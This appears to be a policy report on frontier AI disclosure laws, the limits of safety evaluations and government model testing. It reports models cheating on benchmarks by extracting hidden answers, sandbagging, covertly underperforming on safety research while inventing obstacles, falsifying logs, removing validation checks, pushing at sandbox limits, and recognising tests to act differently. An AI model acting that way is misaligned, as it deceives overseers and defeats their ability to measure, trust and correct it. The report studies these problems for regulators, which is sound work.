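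The requests do not mean that any company has broken the law, and the Commission was still reviewing replies in October. But they show a difference from the American laws, because an EU official who finds a gap in a safety report can ask the developer a specific question, set a deadline and seek a fine if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. SB 53 contains no similar power to ask follow-up questions.

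### What the required documents leave out

Several duties depend on words that the laws do not define. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to explain in a framework how they review risks before using a model "extensively" internally. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively", so a model that 50 researchers use all day might or might not count. The laws also require a new public report when a developer "substantially" modifies a released model, but each developer sets its own criteria for what is substantial. EU providers similarly decide which changes are material enough to require a new assessment.

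Experience in cybersecurity suggests that terms in disclosure laws can stay unsettled for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a federal proposal, cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had still not settled which incidents companies had to report.

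Another weakness is that California receives summaries without the test data. Every three months, a large developer sends the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must describe in its framework how it assesses this risk, and must follow that framework, but it chooses how often and how thoroughly to test, so a developer that carries out few assessments has few to summarise.

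If a model crosses a danger threshold in two of ten tests and the summary reports only that its average score was below the threshold, the summary might break both states' ban on materially misleading statements. Officials could not tell without seeing the ten results. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

Developers may also black out passages in the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. That preserves evidence for a later investigation, but neither law expressly gives officials a right to read the full text on request.

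The most serious problem is that nobody routinely checks whether the documents are accurate. Ziosi and colleagues describe "trust but verify" as an approach that empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, but SB 53 provides little of that power. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it provides no inspections, no access to models and no right to interview staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, makes this its main complaint in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and the statute supports that reading. Illinois will add independent audits from January 2027.

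Penalties do little to make up for the low chance of detection. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold where the fine starts to apply. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in both states, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

### What developers could disclose about internal deployment

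Regulators would learn more from specific questions than from a request for a summary. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal model is related to released ones, how it scores on tests of AI research skills, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models it takes up.
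- **Usage:** which tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors the model, and whether staff have tested if it can fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and what it plans to do if the model behaves worryingly.

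Unlike the usual definition, theirs counts a model as internally deployed even if customers can also use it, provided the developer gives it privileged work such as writing training code or generating data for a successor. The risk comes from the model's access inside the company, so releasing a version to the public does not remove it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest retesting models after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. This would help with models that change a lot between assessments. They acknowledge that the most capable models may soon score near the maximum on the tests they recommend, after which the scores would be of little use for measuring further progress.

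Companies would still be reporting on themselves, but precise answers are easier to check. If a company claims that experts reviewed 80% of the changes to its training code, an investigator can check that figure against the company's records, which isn't possible with a claim that the company "manages risk appropriately."

### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Collecting information and writing reports takes staff time, but the state laws keep this burden fairly low. A developer can meet the public reporting duty with the technical document, often called a system card, that it already publishes with a new model. Companies also commonly publish the scores that Charnock and colleagues want, at least for released models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that this light approach is a strength, because avoiding technical rules and approval before release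 leaves room to learn which risks are real. However, it also leaves officials without much of the information they would need to learn this.

Rules that differ between jurisdictions add to the cost. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes the tension between New York's separate standard and the Trump administration's wish for a single federal one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's approach, finds that governments still disagree on definitions and scope. The statutes in both states partly address this by allowing the state to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own, but Congress has yet to pass one.

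Leaks are a more serious worry because they create a risk of theft and because a description of a company's monitoring could help a model avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues also warn that if a company reveals a sharp shift of computing power to internal research, its rivals may speed up their own research. They recommend that companies publish only general summaries and send the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. Both state laws similarly keep internal-use reports confidential and restrict which officials can read them.

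Confidentiality can also prevent warnings from reaching other governments that need them. The RAISE Act lets New York's office pass reports to other government bodies without making them public. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. More officials would see each warning, but it could also leak from more places.

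The constitutional objection to disclosure laws is that the First Amendment protects Americans from being forced to speak, as well as from government limits on their speech. US courts are usually very sceptical of laws that compel speech. They are more lenient when a business has to give customers factual and uncontroversial information about its products, under a standard the Supreme Court set in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech. The court reasoned that the law made the companies reveal their opinions on contested subjects.

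A developer could make the same argument about SB 53, because whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is contested and the law makes large developers publish their approach to that risk. California could reply that developers choose their own thresholds and need only describe accurately what they do, much as a company describes its accounting methods. The training-data law that xAI is challenging raises a similar question. Incident reports look less vulnerable to this argument than public frameworks, since they mostly contain facts and go confidentially to a regulator. If a court struck down the duty to publish frameworks, California would lose both the documents and a standard to enforce, because SB 53 holds each company to its own framework.

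### China's filing before release

China requires information earlier. Under its 2023 rules, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Besides a summary, the filing includes the company's test questions and a list of blocked keywords. Much of this material concerns whether the service will produce content that the state forbids, so officials learn little from it about whether the model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer there can run a powerful model internally without filing anything under them.

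## What can a safety evaluation establish, and what can it not?

Disclosure laws mostly give governments the results of developers' own tests, so the laws can be no more useful than those tests. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, in order to judge its risk. Capability evaluations measure skills, such as finding flaws in software. Propensity evaluations measure how a model behaves when it has a choice, such as whether it stops at a warning. Both kinds are much better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that it doesn't.

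### From a threat to a decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help a small criminal gang shut down a water company. The evaluators begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm, how, and what they would need from the AI. They might assume that the gang can already trick an employee into revealing a password but cannot write software to attack the pump controllers, and so test whether the model can write it. If that assumption is wrong, the evaluation measures the wrong skill. It would not cover a gang that used the model to attempt hundreds of ordinary break-ins at once.

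The evaluators then choose tasks to stand in for the attack. They can't attack a real water company, so they use practice networks and "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text on a computer. These tasks can be easier than a real attack, because a real network may have no way in and has staff who may notice an intruder. They can also be harder, because a real network may have old equipment that is easier to attack than anything in the exercise.

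Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Evaluators write instructions, supply tools, decide how long the model may work and sometimes train it further. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look harmless, and methods that suit one model may not suit another. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that questions chosen because they drew out one model's ability could leave another model performing near chance.

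Software or another model usually scores the answers, and it can reject a correct solution or accept one that the tested model reached through a bug in the test. A low average score can also hide success on the few tasks that a gang needs help with, such as attacking pump controllers.

Finally, the developer compares the score with a threshold in its safety framework and decides which safeguards to add. No single score marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, so the developer must use judgement to set the threshold and to decide how to treat an unclear result. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A company that required proof of danger before adding safeguards could have released the same models without them.

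### Why failing to find a capability proves little

If the model breaks into the practice network even once by legitimate means, the evaluators know that it can. They should check, however, that it did not memorise the solution from its training data.

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, but it may also have had bad instructions or too little time, or it may have refused or held back. The score is the same in each case. People also keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after its release, so someone may get more out of it next year than the evaluators did in a few weeks.

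A model's failure at a dangerous task is stronger evidence of safety when the evaluators have tried harder than an attacker could. If the model fails with its safeguards removed, an expert helping it and a generous computing budget, a criminal gang with none of these advantages will probably fail too. But that finding applies only to attackers with fewer resources than the evaluators, so it is little evidence of what a foreign intelligence service could do.

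### What a thousand clean runs show

Propensity evaluations face a statistical limit as well. Suppose evaluators run a model 1,000 times and it never does the forbidden thing. Let *p* be its chance of doing so on any one run. The probability of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

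Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.003, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses.

The true failure rate could be zero, but 1,000 runs without a failure are too few to rule out a rate as high as 3,000 in a million. To lower that upper bound to one in a million, the evaluators would need about three million runs without a failure. A single failure in 1,000 runs would raise the bound to about 4,700 in a million.

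The calculation depends on several assumptions, and safety evaluations often break them:

- The runs are independent. If the evaluators used 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the scenario alone determines the outcome, they have really run 50 tests. The bound is then about 6%, or nearly 60,000 failures in a million.
- The grader notices every failure. If it notices only half, the bound doubles to 6,000 in a million.
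- The test runs are a random sample of real use. A malicious user does not choose requests at random, but searches for one that works and then repeats it.
- The model stays the same. An update after the test can change the failure rate.
- The evaluators fixed the number of runs in advance and did not repeat the test until they got a clean result.

Repeating an evaluation reduces only the error that comes from chance. If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, more runs will estimate its test behavior more precisely but won't correct for that difference.

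### When a benchmark measures the wrong thing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. It is valid if its scores reflect the ability people take them to measure. Scores can mislead because the answers have leaked into training data, the grader makes mistakes or success depends on some quirk of the task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included a noughts-and-crosses test on which a small model scored 97%, surprisingly well compared with much larger ones. That test would have ranked the models badly if used as a measure of general planning ability.

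Checking an automatic grader's results by hand doesn't always help. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of an Anthropic model on tasks where it could cheat. The grader marked some runs as cheating, and these looked like grading errors at first because the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in its code differed from the ones it had described.

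Cheating can make a result almost impossible to interpret. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, encountered this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

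METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to find out about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends on what one does with these attempts:

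| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting stolen answers as successes exaggerates Sol's ability to do long projects, because stealing an answer doesn't show that Sol can do the work. Counting them as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved the tasks without cheating, and nobody knows whether that is true. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work.

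The best way to treat a stolen answer also depends on which danger concerns the regulator. A stolen answer doesn't show that a model can do automated research, but extracting hidden source code is itself worrying if the concern is cyberattacks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be a sound expert judgement, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that Sol did not reach the lower "High" threshold either, but METR's published conclusion covered only the Critical threshold.

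A regulator faced with a result like this can check whether its decision would be the same at every plausible value. Suppose a rule imposed extra duties at a horizon of 40 hours, the length of a working week. METR's earlier estimate for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was between 75 and 350 minutes, and that whole range is well below the threshold. Sol would be below it at 11.3 hours and above it at 71. If the regulator cited only the 11.3 hours because it comes from the standard method, the decision would depend on a scoring convention. The regulator should instead treat the test as inconclusive, ask for repaired tasks and the records of the runs with cheating, and consider applying the stricter safeguards in the meantime.

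### Tests that differ from real use

Even a valid test with a reliable grader may be too short or too simple. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in practice. A model may answer the first question properly but give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

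Safety evaluations can also miss problems that arise during long tasks. OpenAI built an internal model to work alone for very long periods and found unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had not captured. According to the company's account, quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the problems appeared during limited, monitored use by its own staff. OpenAI had trained the model to keep going without giving up, and the model persisted even when it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

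Models can behave worse in safety tests than in real use, although one would expect the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in comparable real situations, taken from anonymised records of the company's programming tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

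The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the difference. The test was meant to check whether they would respect warnings. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they worked this out, but in only 22.8% of the runs where they guessed that it tested resistance to malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they took genuine warnings for a trick. That comparison alone can't establish a cause, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Saying only that this was a test made no significant difference. Stating the correct aim raised success substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it.

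The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the result shows that regulators cannot simply assume test scores make a model look better than it is and lower them by a fixed amount, because for these models that correction would have gone in the wrong direction.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. The evidence is strongest for recognition.

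Li and colleagues asked twelve models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Because the researchers asked directly, these scores are closer to an upper limit on how well models detect tests than to how well they do so unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble a company's private traffic.

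Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models have also developed evaluation awareness, going from almost none to near American levels within a few months.

Models often recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor had identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. An evaluator who searched the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Models' written reasoning has become less dependable evidence in general. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* discusses OpenAI's own findings on newer models, which suggest the same.

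Ordinary training can produce this awareness without anyone intending it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stage of reinforcement learning that OpenAI had used only to improve the abilities of its o3 model. Their paper, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, came from a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. At the start of the stage, o3 wrote in 2% of its runs on these tests that it was facing an alignment test. By the end it did so in 20.6%, although the stage had included no alignment training. They suggest that reasoning about how a task is graded helps a model earn reward in many settings, so training may keep selecting for it.

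OpenAI then gave o3 safety training. In one test, which tempted the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%. Reasoning about graders and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write its reasoning down.

Models vary in whether they act on their awareness of being evaluated. Earlier work by Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares this with a study by Knecht and colleagues, in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of models with published weights. Even successive versions of one model can differ. When peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark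 of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured. A developer's statement that its model "showed little evaluation awareness" is therefore close to useless to a regulator on its own, because it could mean that the model can't recognise tests or only that it rarely mentions them.

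### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is performing below one's ability on a test. A model that sandbags on a dangerous-capability evaluation could reach the public with too few safeguards. A developer could train a model to fail, or careless safety training could teach it to underperform instead of refusing openly, so a model can sandbag without planning to deceive anyone.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Taylor and colleagues describe a game in which a "red team" prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers that imitated a much weaker model unless their instructions contained a hidden trigger. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task. Oak did so only on hacking exercises, and its trigger was the number of spaces used to indent a list of tools. The triggers let the red team prove that the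 sandbaggers still had their full ability. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the evaluators.

A "blue team" then had to identify the sandbaggers. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In a second phase it had 80 more hours and could also train the models. A classification counted as correct if the team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or 50% or less for an honest model.

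| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy.

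Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct worked example from the same test restored both sandbagging models' full performance, while examples from other tests were ineffective. But the same training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a sudden improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back.

These results don't give a detection rate for real models. The researchers had only ten models, including those in a practice game, and one blue team. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. But a model that plans its sandbagging in writing would be easier to catch than Cedar or Oak, which could sandbag without doing so.

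Underperformance has since turned up in a model that nobody had trained to underperform. OpenAI noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. The company then gave it matched coding tasks. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. An OpenAI researcher saw no evidence of strategy and suggested that Astra found the tasks dubious but avoided refusing openly. Even if that is right, an evaluator who tests Astra on tasks that look like safety work will underestimate what it can do.

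### How far better methods help

Improved elicitation is the most direct answer to sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on correct examples from the same test before relying on its score. A regulator who only needs to know what the model can do can then use the higher score without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. The method requires correct examples, but for the most dangerous tasks nobody may have one, or it may be too hazardous to write down. Outside evaluators also need permission and technical access to train the model.

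More realistic tests reduce the problem of evaluation awareness, but they go out of date. According to Infobae, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), a review of the company's own methods and their limits, found that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models could look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools reply inconsistently. Li and colleagues want developers to publish a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside the score. That would help a regulator decide which results to discount, but it would not show how the model behaves when it fails to recognise a test.

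Researchers can also look inside a model with probes, simple statistical tools that search its internal activity for patterns linked to deception. In the auditing game, probes correctly flagged deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also gave false alarms on models that behaved oddly, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. At present, a probe's warning is a good reason to investigate a model further but not to block its release.

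Another approach is to search deliberately for failures. OpenAI gives automated auditors large amounts of computing power for this, and they have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and inventing records. Each finding proves there is a problem, but if the auditors find nothing, the regulator again has to judge how thoroughly they searched.

Monitoring after release shows how a system behaves in real use rather than in tests, and it provides far more data. Three million monitored uses without a failure would lower the statistical upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, as long as the monitor misses nothing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends testing throughout a system's life for similar reasons. After incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI paused internal use and based new evaluations on those incidents.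 It found that models that improved on these evaluations also behaved more safely in use.

Monitoring may find a danger only after it has done harm, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot watch what other people do with them. Monitors also miss problems, as when OpenAI's did not flag Astra's poor work on safety research as misalignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that if developers turn every failure they catch into a test and then train models to pass it, they may select for models whose failures go unnoticed. For this reason, METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less.

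A safety case combines these kinds of evidence. Bengio and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. The developer states a specific claim and has to justify each step that leads to it, so a regulator can see which assumption the claim depends on most and ask for better evidence for that assumption.

Suppose a developer claims that its model will sabotage no more than 300 tasks in a million. The claim rests on two figures: the model attempts sabotage in at most 0.3% of tasks, based on 1,000 test runs without sabotage, and a monitor stops 90% of attempts. Multiplying 0.3% by the 10% that get through gives 0.03%, or 300 in a million. The 0.3% figure is unreliable if the model recognised the tests and behaved differently in them. The 90% figure is unreliable if the developer measured the monitor against clumsy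 staged attempts. A model that can hide its intentions in a test may also be good at hiding sabotage from a monitor, so both figures could be wrong for the same reason, and the true rate could be far higher than 300 in a million.

A safety case cannot fix the flaws in this kind of evidence, but it gives outsiders something specific to check. Some outsiders have begun to examine the evaluations themselves. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), from the research group Transluce, describes a six-week project to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

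## Can governments test frontier models themselves?

A government that doubts a developer's test results can run its own tests if it can get the model, the staff and the computing power. Britain and the United States each have a public body for this work, and both depend on developers agreeing to take part.

### The British and American testing bodies

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023. The institute is a research directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or hold back a release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, citing the department's own annual report. They add that the institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers'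 goodwill.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A recent executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. A director hired in April lost the job within days and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

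| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Annual budget | About eight times the American centre's | $10 million |
| Leadership | Permanent | Acting head, who also runs NIST |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary access before release; research agreement with Google DeepMind | Earlier agreements for access to major Anthropic and OpenAI models before and after release |
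| Publication | Publishes test findings | Stopped publishing its assessments in 2026 |

The British budget is growing. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports another £120 million for the institute in the autumn Budget.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, from the start, the American agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

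### What each level of access can show

Testers can have anything from an ordinary customer account to free access to a company's records, so a report that a government "tested" a model means little unless the reader knows how much access the testers had.

| Access | Question it can help answer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the public version | What can an ordinary user get from the model? | Whether a refusal conceals an ability |
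| Testing without safeguards | What could someone do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards? | Whether the model is performing at its best |
| Fine-tuning | Can a little extra training bring out more ability? | Whether the model already had the ability or has just learned it |
| Inspecting internals | Does the model's internal activity suggest deception or recognition of a test? | Whether the signal is a false alarm |
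| Reading company records | What did the developer's own tests and internal use reveal? | Anything the company did not record |

Suppose a tester asks a model how to carry out a dangerous step in chemistry and it refuses. With a customer account, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked for that wording. A version without safeguards tries to answer but gets the step wrong, which looks reassuring. After training on a few correct answers to similar questions, it gets the step right. The tester still doesn't know whether the model had been holding back, but does know that someone who stole the model and had the same examples could get the answer. The tester might then find in the company's records that its own staff had obtained a correct answer months earlier and left it out of their summary.

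Deeper access also requires more from the developer, because testers who fine-tune a model or inspect its internals need engineering help and a secure place to work. If they work on the developer's machines to keep the weights safe, the developer controls when they can work and what they can see.

### What state testing has found

The British institute expected to use its hardest cyber test for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50 in usage charges, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model devised attack tactics the institute had never seen in its tests. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, said models had got past the obstacles the first time his team tried them.

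The institute tested a pre-release version without the safeguards against cyberattacks that OpenAI puts on its public models. The result therefore describes the danger if someone steals the model or bypasses its safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of what a paying customer could do, and it doesn't measure how well the safeguards work.

OpenAI had put the model on sale two weeks before the institute published its findings on 1 December, so the test had no effect on the release. It was still useful for defence. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, treated the finding as urgent. It warned organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and told them to disconnect any system that did not need the internet.

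The AI Security Institute has also measured how long such abilities stay in the hands of a few companies. In its cyber tests, two recent models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability could become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. This estimate is rough because the gap could change again, but network defenders can treat it as an approximate deadline.

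In the United States, the latest published results came from the centre's private partner, the data company Scale AI. Scale developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use. The questions test whether a model gives correct information, but a novice might still fail to turn a correct answer into a working chemical, so the scores do not directly measure the risk of attack.

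DualChem's designers made sure that no model had seen the questions before. NIST has adopted the same principle in a programme that grades models on data that outsiders can't train on (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Government testers can't publish everything if they want their tests to keep working.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that created a separate route for testing models before release. Concern about Claude Mythos Preview prompted it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

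1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a threshold for concern.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
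4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testing centre, has only a consulting role. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation. That draft also gave the government 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

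The 30 days in the text come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. If a developer gives those partners a further month, the public release comes about two months after the government first sees the model. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping to design a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

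The order does not require developers to take part, and its text rules out using it to create a licensing system. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials might still impose "soft mandates". This is a fair question, because the administration used export controls in the same month to force Anthropic to withdraw models. Other developers may not feel free to decline an invitation after seeing that.

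The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when testing would start. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret.

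### Is government testing itself unaccountable?

The complaint that governments now test models in secret is well founded for the United States. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that days after Trump signed the order, the administration directed the civilian centre to stop issuing public assessments. She wants the government to state publicly what counts as a covered model, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn. When she wrote, about 100 organisations had early access under unpublished criteria. Early access matters commercially as well as for security, because a bank that has it can repair its systems while a competitor without it waits.

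Officials have a good reason to classify the test itself, because its contents could help an attacker and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass. De Mooy accepts this but argues that it does not justify hiding the threshold, the length of a review or its outcome. For decades, the government has published the encryption strength at which export controls begin while keeping its assessment methods secret.

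The comparison works less well for the threshold than for the rest, because an engineer can count the bits in an encryption key before building anything, whereas nobody knows a model's hacking score until the model exists. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether a review will follow. A published compute threshold could warn them, but only as a rough first filter. Publishing how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided would be easier and would reveal very little.

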